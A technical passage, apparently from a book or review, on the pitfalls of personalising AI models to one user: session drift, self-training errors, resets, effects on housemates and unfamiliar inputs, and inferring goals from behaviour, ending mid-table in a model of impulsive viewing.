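Suppose Ana sounds hoarse in all five recordings, and in one of them she says "open up the house" when she means "close". The hoarseness may be a trait, a stable feature of her voice that the assistant should learn, or it may come from a passing circumstance, such as a cold. If it comes from a cold, adapting to it will make the assistant work less well once she recovers. The wrong word is a slip, which the assistant should ignore.

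A slip usually affects a single example, so the assistant may notice that one recording is unlike the others, though that recording could also be another wording Ana uses. Temporary circumstances are harder to spot because they make the examples resemble one another, just as traits do. The assistant can't tell from five recordings made in one evening whether Ana is always hoarse. It needs a recording from another day or outside information, such as Ana mentioning her cold. Even with repeated recordings, it can't tell whether a stable trait is a habit she wants to change.

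### Why a longer session doesn't solve the problem

In the keyboard example, suppose Ana's touches also shift depending on how she is holding the phone that day. The distance between a touch and its target is then

x = θ + d + e

where θ is her true average, d is a shift that every touch in the session shares, and e is the noise in that one touch. If d has variance D across sessions and e has variance S, the mean of n touches from one session has an expected squared error of

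D + S/n

More touches reduce only the second term. If Ana spreads the same n touches evenly over k sessions, and the shifts are independent, the error is

D/k + S/n

If S is 4 square millimetres, as before, and D is 0.5, the error is 0.75 with 16 touches from one session and 0.56 with 64. More touches from that session cannot bring it below 0.5. With 16 touches spread over four sessions, the error is 0.375.

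A single session can also look more reliable than it is, because its examples agree with one another. If a company measures only the noise within sessions, its shrinkage formula will give the user's mean too much weight. With T at 1, as before, the weight on a one-session mean should never exceed T/(T + D), or two thirds. Estimating D requires recordings of the same people on several days.

### Accuracy on the same day and on a later day

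Yang, Soh and colleagues (2024), in *EMGBench*, measured the effect of a change of session on gesture recognition from muscle signals. They trained models on other people and fine-tuned them on one user. For the same-session test, they fine-tuned on the first 80% of the user's session and tested on the rest. For the later-session test, they fine-tuned on the user's whole first session and tested on the second. The table shows accuracy:

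| Dataset | Second session | Same session, adapted | Later session, unadapted | Later session, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapgMyo | Another day | 97.7% | 47.9% | 62.1% |
| Hyser | Another day | 96.7% | 72.5% | 60.1% |
| UCI | Same day | 97.4% | 79.8% | 93.5% |
| FlexWear-HD | About an hour later, sensors left on | 99.3% | 81.7% | 99.1% |

On CapgMyo, adaptation still helped on another day, but far less than within the same session. On Hyser, it lowered accuracy by 12 points, possibly because fine-tuning on a single day undid what the model had learned about variation between days. Before adaptation, the model had been trained on both sessions from every other person.

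Performance barely dropped on FlexWear-HD, which suggests that an hour's wait matters little if the sensors stay in place. The datasets also use different sensors and gestures, so the comparison is rough. Yang and colleagues list fatigue, sweat, drying gel and shifting electrodes among the likely causes of change.

A more recent study found a similar drop. Odeyemi and Zhang (2026), in *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding*, tested their muscle-signal encoder on ten people who repeated seven grips on two days, with the electrodes removed in between. They trained only on data from the first day. The encoder's macro-F1 was 0.978 on other repetitions from that day and 0.688 on the second day. Their user-only classifier fell from 0.861 to 0.540.

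The first day's scores poorly predicted who would be affected. Three people with perfect scores that day scored 0.871, 0.780 and 0.563 on the second. Test data should therefore come from a later day than the calibration examples.

In *Influence of electrode placement on the recognition of different gesture categories*, accuracy was about 98% within a person's own data, 80% on another day and 75% on people who were not in the training data. A person's signals on another day were nearly as hard to recognise as a stranger's. The gap can widen with time. *MyoFlow* (2026) reports that a model trained on the first day gained 2.01 percentage points from two new repetitions on day 2, and 8.44 points on day 11.

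### Learning from the system's own guesses

An assistant could try to keep up with changes in the user's behaviour by continuing to adapt after calibration. In self-training, it treats its own prediction for each new input as the correct label and learns from it. This needs no effort from the user, but when a prediction is wrong, the assistant learns from an incorrect label.

Suppose an assistant represents each phrase by a single number. The prototypes for intents A and B are 0.30 and 0.80, so the boundary between them is 0.55. The user says a phrase that means B, but the assistant represents it as 0.50 and classifies it as A. The assistant then moves A's prototype a fifth of the way towards the phrase, to 0.34, which shifts the boundary to 0.57. When the user repeats the phrase, A's prototype moves to 0.372 and the boundary to 0.586.

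The assistant would originally have read a B phrase at 0.58 correctly, but now it reads the phrase as A, and learning from it moves the boundary to 0.607. Genuine A phrases pull the prototype back, but may not pull it back far enough. If a genuine A phrase at 0.30 follows every misread phrase at 0.50, A's prototype eventually hovers around 0.40 and the boundary around 0.60.

Odeyemi and Zhang saw the same kind of reinforcement when they retrained their encoder on its own guesses from the second day. They kept only high-confidence guesses, but only about 67% of those were right. Macro-F1 fell by 0.012, and only two of the ten people benefited. *ALIGN* (2026) warns of similar reinforcement in systems that turn brain activity into text, where a large change between sessions can make the guesses systematically wrong.

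Self-training can ruin a model over a long period. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) studied image classifiers that kept adapting to pictures with slowly changing distortions. Errors accumulated until some classifiers assigned almost every picture to a few classes.

Feature alignment doesn't require guessing labels. It shifts and rescales the new day's embeddings so that each dimension has the same mean and variance as on the first day. In Odeyemi and Zhang's test, this helped all ten people and raised macro-F1 by 0.029 on average, about as much as one labelled repetition of each gesture. That gain is only a tenth of what the model lost between the two days. Alignment could also introduce errors if the user mostly made one gesture on the new day, because the mean would change even if her signals for each gesture hadn't.

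### Recalibrating a brain-computer interface

Continued adaptation works better when the user's behaviour shows what she meant. Some of the best evidence comes from brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a device.

Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, worked with a paralysed man, T5, who moves a cursor by attempting to move his hand. A decoder converts signals from electrodes in his brain into the cursor's velocity. The signals change from day to day, so a decoder can become almost unusable after a week or two. To recalibrate it, the user normally has to stop what he is doing and move the cursor to a series of known targets.

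Wilson and colleagues' method, PRI-T, infers the targets from ordinary use. A statistical model uses the cursor's path to estimate which point on the screen the user was trying to reach at each moment. PRI-T then retrains the decoder on these estimates, giving more weight to those with higher confidence.

The decoder's own output produces the path, so this is a form of self-training. But T5 watches the cursor and steers it back when it moves the wrong way. The complete path therefore contains information about his goal that the decoder's first guess lacked. In the example with A and B, this would be like the user rephrasing a misread request until the assistant understood it, and the assistant then learning from the whole exchange.

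Wilson and colleagues first simulated 60 days of drift. By the end, a fixed decoder took 9.57 seconds to reach a target, while one retrained on known targets took 1.54 seconds. A decoder updated daily with PRI-T took 1.50 seconds, but one updated only once, after 60 days, took 7.91 seconds. PRI-T can follow a series of small changes but can't reliably recover from one large change.

Daily alignment of the brain signals took about twice as long as retraining on known targets. Each alignment added a small error that later ones couldn't remove, whereas PRI-T could correct earlier errors. Feature alignment may therefore be adequate for a single change of day, as it was with the muscle signals, but unreliable when each alignment builds on many earlier ones.

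T5 then used PRI-T for four weeks with no further training on known targets. For most of that time, it gave him faster control than either alignment or a fixed decoder. The fixed decoder partly recovered by itself, from 6.83 seconds per target on day 14 to 3.61 on day 28, so some of the change in his signals was evidently temporary. The test had only one participant, and drift may be slower or faster in other people.

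A speech interface can let the user confirm its output more directly. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a man with paralysis used at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. After each sentence, he could correct the text and rate its accuracy, while the decoder kept retraining in the background. According to *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), these updates use sentences that he has confirmed as correct.

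The decoder got 53.3% of the user's 183,060 sentences right immediately. He corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. Card and colleagues also upgraded the decoder during this period, so the ratings don't show how much the continual retraining contributed.

### Learning from backspaces

People who type already signal many errors by deleting them. Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *X2T*, used this signal to improve typing systems for people who can't operate a keyboard. X2T starts with an existing interface, which gives each possible word or character u a probability π₀(u | x) based on the user's input x. A second model predicts the probability that the user will keep u instead of deleting it. X2T multiplies the two:

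π(u | x) ∝ P(keep | x, u) · π₀(u | x)

Suppose the existing interface gives "come" a probability of 60% and "home" 40%, and the second model predicts that the user would keep "come" 20% of the time and "home" 90%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.12 for "come" and 0.36 for "home", so X2T chooses "home" with a probability of 75%. After each choice, X2T records whether the user pressed backspace and updates the second model.

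Twelve people tried X2T by looking at one of eight words on a screen while a webcam recorded their eyes. The existing interface became less accurate during the session, probably because people moved their heads and the light changed. X2T kept its initial accuracy and did better than the existing interface for ten of the twelve people. Backspaces were a reliable signal of errors, since people deleted wrong words and kept correct ones in 98.6% of cases.

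In a pilot with one user of a brain-computer interface, X2T chose correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the existing interface. This comparison may favour X2T because Gao and colleagues ran the existing interface on signals the user had produced while using X2T, and their webcam study showed that people adjust their behaviour to the interface they are using.

X2T was also tested on recorded handwriting from 60 people. For four people chosen at random, interfaces trained on their own writing recognised 99.5%, 46.3%, 97.5% and 99.3% of their characters. When one person's interface was used on another person's writing, accuracy was between 0.2% and 6.1%. Guessing among the 27 characters would give about 4%.

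Those figures show strong personalisation, but perhaps to more than handwriting style. People's letters are similar enough that an interface adapted to one writer should usually read some of another's. The test replayed recorded drawings with added noise, so X2T may have partly memorised those drawings.

A voice assistant could treat "undo" or "no, not that" the way X2T treats a backspace. But X2T counts every action that the user doesn't delete as correct. If an assistant trained this way locks the door but doesn't adjust the heating, Ana may fall asleep before she notices, and the assistant would count its mistake as correct.

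### Preventing and undoing the damage

The most direct remedy for an unrepresentative session is to spread the examples over several days. Ana could record two phrases on the first evening, so her command works immediately, and add one on each of the next three evenings.

In *SilentWear* (Spacone, Frey and colleagues, 2026), a neckband that recognises eight commands from muscle signals was less accurate on days missing from its training data. Four people used it in three sessions on different days. When the training data included all three days, the system recognised 84.8% of spoken commands and 77.5% of silently mouthed ones. When it was trained on two days and tested on the third, it recognised 71.1% and 59.3%.

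One person's results were especially poor in one session, perhaps because the band was looser that day. Two days of data evidently don't cover all the ways a third can differ. But about ten minutes of new recordings raised average accuracy from 70% to 80% for spoken commands and from 58% to 72% for silent ones. Starting from the model trained on the earlier days also worked better than training a new one.

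The assistant could also ask the user about doubtful labels. In the example with A and B, the phrase at 0.50 is close to the boundary, so the assistant could ask which intent the user meant. It would then move B's prototype instead of A's. After two such answers, B would be at 0.692 and the boundary at 0.496, and the assistant would classify the phrase correctly.

Asking questions takes up the user's time, and the system's confidence is an imperfect guide to when to ask, as the wrong labels in Odeyemi and Zhang's work show. Sometimes the system can use context instead of asking. *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* uses knowledge of the task to decide whether to keep a guessed label, replace it or discard the example.

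A device can also stop adapting after calibration. A fixed model can't reinforce its own errors, and some users' signals are stable enough for it to keep working. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* reports three months of use without recalibration. But a fixed model can't follow lasting changes in behaviour. The man in Card and colleagues' study switched from voiced to silent speech because it took less effort, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute.

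If the model does keep adapting, the device can occasionally reset it. Lim and colleagues compared a full reset at fixed intervals with a partial reset, which restores the layers nearest the output when predictions become concentrated on too few classes. Accuracy on three levels of difficulty was:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Continued adaptation | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
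| With full resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| With partial resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |

Full resets prevented collapse but discarded useful learning along with the errors, so accuracy dropped after each one. Resets also don't help if the original model is badly wrong. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that, with a different image model at the hardest level, every method with resets did worse than a method called ROID run without them. But Lim and colleagues found that full resets raised ROID's accuracy from 14% to 26% with the same type of model. ROID's results without resets varied widely between runs, which may explain the disagreement.

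Resetting to the shared model would also delete Ana's bedtime command, so the assistant should keep her original recordings and rebuild the command's prototype from them after a reset. If those recordings are the problem, because she had a cold that evening, she will have to make new ones.

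## Effects on other people and on unfamiliar inputs

The owner's housemates may also use an adapted model, and everyone sometimes says things that match none of its commands. Adaptation can make the model perform worse in both situations, and tests on the owner's usual commands won't detect the damage.

### How one person's adaptation reaches others

If Ana's household shares one adapted model, her housemates' requests also go through a model fitted to her. An adapted model can also pass to a new person, for example when someone sells a wristband without resetting it. And a company may merge many users' updates into the shared model that everyone receives. In federated averaging, a common way to do this, the server computes the new shared weights as

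θ = Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) θᵢ

where θᵢ is the set of weights after training on device i, nᵢ is the number of examples on that device and n is the total across devices. If Ana supplies a thousandth of the examples, the average includes only a thousandth of her change, so one person's habits have little effect in a large group. They matter more when few people take part or when one of them supplies most of the data. *Personalized Digital Health Modeling with Adaptive Support Users* (2026) warns that treating very different users alike can cause negative transfer, in which other people's data makes the model worse for an individual.

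Giving each user a separate copy protects housemates and later owners, although other users remain exposed if the company still merges updates from that copy into a shared model. The copy can be small. *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (Muller, Tóth and Roberts, 2026) describes speech recognisers that store only a LoRA correction for each patient. For a man with severe dysarthria after a stroke, a 63-megabyte correction reduced the character error rate from 29.5% to 13.9%. Full fine-tuning reached 11.4%, and a 115-megabyte correction came within 0.66 percentage points of that with about 3.7% of the storage full fine-tuning needed.

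On a shared device, separate copies work only if the device can identify the speaker. *Homebot* (2026) describes a home assistant that compares an embedding of the speaker's voice with samples from each household member. It can then separate personal context from shared context, such as schedules and device names.

Some voices in a household are hard to tell apart. *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2021) added a scoring model adapted to each household. In simulated households of two to seven similar voices, this reduced the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common) by 45% to 71%. On Amazon's own recordings, it reduced the rate by 49%.

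Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *AFA*, tested what happens when a chatbot mixes up its users. In each of 15 pairs, two synthetic users took turns asking GPT-4o questions. With one pooled history and no user profiles, 35.7% of answers leaned towards the user who had asked. With a profile and a separate history for each user, 60.3% did. In one pooled conversation, a rock fan who asked about clothes got advice about pastel hair and floral make-up, taken from the other user's questions.

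Al-Ratrout and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer written for the right person, so a generic answer that suits both people equally usually counts as wrong. The 35.7% score therefore doesn't support their conclusion that pooling pulls answers towards the wrong person, which they base on the score being below 50%. Most of the improvement may also have come from the profiles. When the system had to build its profiles from the conversation alone, the score reached only 41% after 20 turns.

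### A wristband adapted to someone else

In *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, Kaifosh and Reardon (2025) measured how a model adapted to one person performs for another. Their team at Meta built a wristband that turns muscle signals into text. The wearer holds her fingers together as if around a pen and writes on a table or her leg. The largest shared model had 60.2 million weights and was trained on data from 6,527 people.

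Kaifosh and Reardon personalised the model for another 40 people by fine-tuning every weight on 1 to 20 minutes of each person's handwriting. They tested the result on three separate sessions, each in a different posture. The training data came from random prompts across all the person's remaining sessions, so it probably represented that person better than 20 minutes from a single sitting would.

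With a shared model trained on 6,400 people, 20 minutes of personal data improved median performance by 16%. For the largest model, personalisation helped 35 of the 40 people (88%), and the median relative improvement was 8.35%. This is probably lower than 16% because it is the median of each person's change, while the 16% compares the group's median error rate before and after personalisation.

Kaifosh and Reardon then tested each adapted model on the other 39 people. The adapted model beat the shared model in only 7% of these pairings, and in the median pairing it made 8.86% more errors. If the shared model gets 10 characters in 100 wrong for someone, at these rates her own adapted model would get about 9.2 wrong and another person's would get about 10.9 wrong.

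These losses are small compared with those in X2T's handwriting test, where one writer's interface recognised almost none of another's characters. One likely reason is that fine-tuning changed the wristband's model only slightly. Kaifosh and Reardon used lower learning rates for shared models trained on more people, and the rate for the largest was about a tenth of the rate for a model trained on 25 people.

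Models trained from scratch on one person worked badly for other people. Kaifosh and Reardon trained 100 such models, each on a different person, to recognise gestures such as finger pinches and thumb swipes. For 98 of the 100 people, no one else's model did better than their own. No one's model worked well for others in general, and there were no obvious groups of similar people, so a company couldn't easily help a new user by finding a suitable stranger's model.

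The people whose handwriting the shared model misread most often gained the most from personalisation. The correlation between a person's error rate before adaptation and their relative improvement ranged from 0.45 to 0.71, depending on how many people's handwriting the shared model was trained on. A few people with low initial error rates got worse results. The keyboard calculation predicts the same pattern, because adaptation adds noise for everyone but corrects a large error only for unusual users.

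All these models went through 300 passes over the personal data. Kaifosh and Reardon also tried early stopping, which keeps the version of the model from the pass with the lowest error on separate data. With early stopping, the best-served people no longer lost accuracy, and the losses on other people shrank, probably because the adapted models stayed closer to the shared one. But they chose the stopping point using the test data, which makes losses less likely to appear. A real product would need extra labelled examples from the user to choose the stopping point.

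Personalisation also matters less as the shared model improves. For a model trained on 25 people, 20 minutes of personal data helped as much as 14,000 more minutes of data from other people. For a model trained on 200 people, about one minute of personal data matched the benefit of 14,000 more minutes from others. Less personal data was needed because the extra 14,000 minutes added less to a model that had already learned from many people, not because personal data became more useful.

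### Personal accuracy and general accuracy

*FedAvg for HAR* (Peretti, De Luna and colleagues, 2026) compared personal and general accuracy in activity recognition. Fifteen people wore motion sensors during eight activities, such as walking, lying down and climbing stairs. Each person's device trained a model on 80% of that person's data, and a server merged the models over 200 rounds. Each device also kept a personalised copy of the merged model, trained further on its owner's data.

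The personalised models scored above 0.8 on their owners' test data but only 0.55 to 0.70 on test data from all 15 people. The merged model scored 0.81 on everyone's data, so personalisation lowered general accuracy by 11 to 26 percentage points. Models trained on only one person's data did even worse on everyone's data, at 0.3 to 0.6, while a model trained on all the data in one place scored 0.89.

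The loss can also affect the owner. In another experiment, Peretti and colleagues removed one activity from each person's data before training. The merged model could still learn that activity from other people's data, and for all 15 people it recognised the missing activity better than their personalised model did. If someone never ran during calibration, adaptation might make the device worse at recognising her first run. Peretti and colleagues suggest keeping the merged model to check for unusual activities.

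The 15 people each supplied about 1,300 short stretches of training data, far more than a few examples. The general test data also came from them, so the results don't show how well any of the models would work for anyone else.

A shared model can be much less accurate for people outside its training data. In *SplashNet*, Hadidi, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that an existing model for typing with muscle signals got 22.5% of characters wrong for people in its training data and 55.4% wrong for new people. Its developers had compared versions of the model on later sessions from the same people it was trained on, which favours a version that memorises their idiosyncrasies. Hadidi and colleagues instead compared models on four people from outside the training data.

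Hadidi and colleagues also found that a training method that improves accuracy on new people can slightly reduce it for the person a model is personalised to. During training, they masked more than half of the input on average so that the model would rely less on complicated patterns that few people share. Masking reduced the error rate on new people from 47.2% to 42.6%. After fine-tuning on a person's own data, however, the error rate was 7.5% with masking and 6.9% without it, apparently because some of the masked patterns were useful for that person. When the researchers also rescaled each signal continuously during use, masking no longer hurt the personalised models.

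Adaptation can damage a model's other abilities too. In *FiLM-Based Speaker Conditioning of a SpeechLLM for Pathological Speech Recognition* (2026), Muller and colleagues adapted a speech model to people with speech disorders by applying LoRA to all its layers. This reduced the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about speech from 52.7% to 8.6%. Such a low score suggests that the model had largely stopped giving answers in the required form. Another version left the original weights unchanged and adjusted the model's calculations using an embedding of the speaker's voice. Setting that embedding to zero restores the original model for other speakers.

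When a model is personalised with text histories, using someone else's history may do little harm. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a frozen language model that predicted how users would categorise news articles. With a user's own history, accuracy was 2.3 points higher than for a model trained without histories. Most of the advantage of a user's own history over a random stranger's came from the topics it covered, since category labels alone reproduced 86% of the gap. For users absent from the training data, accuracy was only 0.65 points higher with their own history than with a similar user's, a difference that could be due to chance.

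Many people share an interest in football or politics, so one reader's history can be used in place of another's. Muscle signals depend on anatomy and how each person moves, which may be why the wristband models transferred less well to other people.

### Requests that match no command

Suppose a housemate asks Ana, "Did you close up the tent?" The assistant should reject this input as out-of-scope because it matches none of the intents the assistant knows. But if the question is too similar to Ana's phrase "close up the house", the assistant may lock the front door instead.

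Prajapati and Pushp (2026), in *Does Personalization Break Trust?*, studied whether learning new commands makes such mistakes more common. They trained DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, on the original commands in each of five datasets. They then used LoRA to teach it new commands from five examples each. To decide what to reject, they scored each input as

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ P(k | x)

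so an input gets a high score when the model gives no command a high probability.

They measured rejection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows how many out-of-scope inputs a system catches, and how many genuine commands it wrongly rejects, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals

AUROC = P(s(x_out) > s(x_in))

where x_out is a random out-of-scope input and x_in is a random genuine command. Ties count as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

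For example, suppose two out-of-scope inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine commands score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Pairing each out-of-scope input with each command gives six pairs. The out-of-scope input scores higher in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, but an assistant still needs one to decide what to reject.

AUROC fell on all five datasets. The table also shows how many false acceptances (out-of-scope inputs that the adapted model failed to reject) were classified as new commands. The last column shows the share expected if false acceptances were spread evenly over all commands.

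| Dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | False acceptances assigned to new commands | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.964 | 0.886 | 68% | 3.3% |
| Banking77 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 54% | 7.7% |
| HWU64 | 0.866 | 0.769 | 55% | 9.3% |
| SNIPS | 0.945 | 0.687 | 90% | 33.3% |
| MASSIVE | 0.842 | 0.787 | 32% | 9.8% |

On CLINC150, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 3.6% to 11.4%. Performance dropped most on SNIPS, possibly because it has only seven intents, so two new ones make a bigger difference than five do in CLINC150.

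The training method may explain why so many false acceptances were for the new commands. Adaptation used only examples of those commands, so it rewarded the model for choosing them but never penalised it for choosing one when the user wanted something else or nothing at all. Including examples of the original commands, or near-misses like those in Marcovitz's classifiers, might reduce these errors.

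Prajapati and Pushp offer a related explanation. After adaptation, the embeddings of out-of-scope inputs were closer to those of known commands, relative to the spread within each command. Across all 25 runs, larger shifts tended to come with larger drops in AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.61. But this correlation depends heavily on SNIPS and was not statistically significant within any single dataset.

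LoRA also did more damage than full fine-tuning on every dataset. On CLINC150, AUROC was 0.947 after full fine-tuning and 0.886 after LoRA. Training fewer weights evidently doesn't guarantee a smaller change in behaviour. But the learning rate for LoRA was 50 times higher, so the difference may come from the settings rather than LoRA itself.

### Rejecting by distance instead of confidence

Much of the measured drop came from using the model's confidence to decide which inputs to reject. Softmax calculates this confidence by comparing the commands only with one another, so an input that is far from every command can still get high confidence. For example, in a prototype classifier with two commands, an input at squared distances of 1 and 5 from the prototypes gets a top probability of 98%, and so does an input at squared distances of 101 and 105. Prajapati and Pushp's classifier has a trained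 output layer instead of prototypes, but its softmax also depends only on the differences between scores.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the examples of a command, allowing for how much those examples normally vary. The squared distance from an embedding z to the average cₖ of command k is

d²(z, cₖ) = (z − cₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − cₖ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the embeddings vary around their command's average in each direction and how those variations are correlated. The assistant finds the closest command to the input and rejects the input if its distance from that command is too large.

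Suppose embeddings have two independent dimensions, and examples of each command have a variance of 0.04 in the first and 0.01 in the second. An input that differs from a command's average by 0.3 in only the first dimension has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.09/0.04, or 2.25. An input that differs by 0.3 in only the second has a squared distance of 0.09/0.01, or 9. Both inputs have the same Euclidean distance from the average, but the second is much more unusual for that command.

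When Prajapati and Pushp used Mahalanobis distance both before and after adaptation, the drop shrank from 0.078 to 0.004 on CLINC150 and from 0.258 to 0.091 on SNIPS. On the other three datasets, it was between 0.023 and 0.027. Adaptation therefore made the confidence scores much less useful for rejection, but the embeddings still contained most of the information needed to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

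Switching an already adapted model to the distance score raised AUROC from 0.886 to 0.970 on CLINC150 and clearly improved results on SNIPS and MASSIVE. On Banking77 and HWU64, the averages improved, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Prajapati and Pushp also combined the distance score with a restricted form of LoRA, but this added little. With the combination, 30% of the remaining false acceptances on CLINC150 were still assigned to new commands, about nine times the rate expected by chance.

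The calculation took 2.2 milliseconds per request on one processor core, and the stored averages and covariance used less than 3 megabytes. However, because LoRA changes the encoder, the device has to recalculate all the averages after adaptation. To do that as Prajapati and Pushp did, it would need examples of the original commands, which the manufacturer would have to supply.

### Forgetting the original commands

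Prajapati and Pushp say that adaptation preserved accuracy on known commands, but they measured this only on the newly taught ones. Accuracy on the original commands fell by 8 to 31 percentage points, depending on the dataset. If Ana's assistant had handled 95 of every 100 ordinary requests correctly, it would handle between 64 and 87 after such a fall. It might carry out her bedtime command perfectly but become noticeably worse at setting alarms.

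This happened even though Prajapati and Pushp froze the output weights for the original commands. LoRA still changed the encoder, and the new commands' output weights could give a request for an original command a higher score than the correct command's weights did. Rejecting inputs by Mahalanobis distance doesn't solve this, because it doesn't change which command the assistant chooses for the requests it accepts.

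The results may not carry over to other systems, because most of the experiments used DistilBERT and some used MiniLM, both far smaller than current language models. Each main result is an average of only five runs with different random seeds. Only CLINC150 came with its own out-of-scope inputs. For the other four datasets, Prajapati and Pushp withheld some intents from training and treated requests for them as out of scope. The out-of-scope requests in Banking77, for example, are all banking questions, whereas a home assistant also hears conversations and television.

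Ana could avoid most of this forgetting by adding a prototype and changing nothing else, since the assistant could then reassign requests only to her new command. With a fixed distance threshold, it would accept everything it accepted before, plus inputs close to the new prototype. Some of those inputs would be out of scope, so this method can also increase false acceptances. But the new errors would all involve one command, and Ana could undo them by deleting it.

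## When fitting behaviour works against the user's goals

Suppose Ana sets her alarm for 6:30 because she wants to run before work. On four mornings in five, she presses snooze and gets up at 6:50. An assistant that learns from her behaviour might move the alarm to 6:50. It would predict her mornings better, but she would lose the run she used to manage one morning in five.

This change would pass a test on held-out data. Suppose the assistant adapts to 20 mornings and tests itself on the next 20. The shared model, which assumes that people get up when the alarm first rings, predicts about 4 of the 20 test mornings correctly. The adapted model predicts about 16, so a comparison of the two would favour deploying it. This isn't overfitting, because the pattern continues on new mornings. But the test measures how well the assistant predicts what Ana does, and she wanted help doing something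 else.

The error can also grow. If Ana snoozes out of habit, she will probably snooze at 6:50 too and get up at 7:10. The assistant then moves the alarm to 7:10, and after two more updates it rings at 7:50. Each new model predicts her recent mornings better than the last one.

### Several reasons for the same choice

Ana might snooze because she would rather sleep than run, which is a preference. She might wrongly believe she can still fit in a run if she gets up at 6:50, which is an error. She might press snooze out of habit before she is awake enough to decide. Or her bedroom might be too cold until the heating comes on, which is a constraint. A later alarm is the right response only if she prefers to sleep. If the cold is the problem, the assistant should turn the heating on earlier.

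More mornings of the same kind may not reveal the reason. Suppose the assistant considers only preference and habit, thinks them equally likely, and expects Ana to snooze 80% of the time under either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she prefers to sleep is

P(preference | mornings) = 0.5 · P(mornings | preference) / [0.5 · P(mornings | preference) + 0.5 · P(mornings | habit)]

Both explanations for her snoozing give the observed mornings the same probability, so each is still 50% likely after 500 mornings, just as it was after five. Other kinds of data could help. For example, if the cold is to blame, she should snooze less in July.

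Jiang and colleagues had to interpret ambiguous behaviour when they built the artificial users for PersonaMem-v3, their test of personal assistants. In nearly 64% of the social-media events they started from, the user had skipped a post, perhaps out of dislike, distraction or hurry. They inferred nothing from a single skip but treated many similar skips within a short time as a sign of dislike. Repeated skips are less likely to be accidental, but someone who keeps skipping exercise videos might dislike exercise or feel guilty about not doing any.

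### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this problem extends. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The resulting behaviour is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

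p(R) = π

An observer sees only the user's behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so more data can't help. They prove that, for any reward function, some planner (a way of turning a reward function into behaviour) produces exactly π, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Ana's snoozing is therefore consistent with her wanting to sleep and pursuing that well, wanting to run and pursuing that badly, or wanting nothing at all.

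It might seem reasonable to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program can also be used to compute π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π alone. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because each needs only π and a few extra lines of code:

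- Ana values nothing and simply follows π.
- Ana values exactly the actions in π and always takes the action she values most.
- Ana dislikes exactly the actions in π and always takes the action she values least.

A realistic explanation needs a longer program. If Ana wants to run but gives too much weight to the next 20 minutes of sleep, the program has to specify how strong this bias is and when it applies. Favouring simpler programs also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

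The argument about simplicity has gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that realistic explanations need longer programs. But the first theorem, that any goal can fit any behaviour, doesn't depend on the choice of language or on this conjecture.

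In practice, nobody would conclude that Ana hates snoozing and does it out of perversity. People rule this out by making assumptions about what others usually want and how they usually go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They say people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives, and they hope a few such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data. An assistant's designers have to supply these assumptions, because no record of Ana's mornings contains them.

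### More use with less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model an online platform in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume that each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and that only the reflective self's wishes count as what the user wants.

The user views a series of items, such as videos. After each one, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may keep the user watching, with probability p after each item. An item is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards. The user could have spent the time on something else worth W. The expected number of items viewed, T, and the expected benefit, S, are

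T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the viewing the user wanted, and the second covers the rest. If S would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform, and both values are zero.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8:

| Probability of impulsive viewing, p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
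| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

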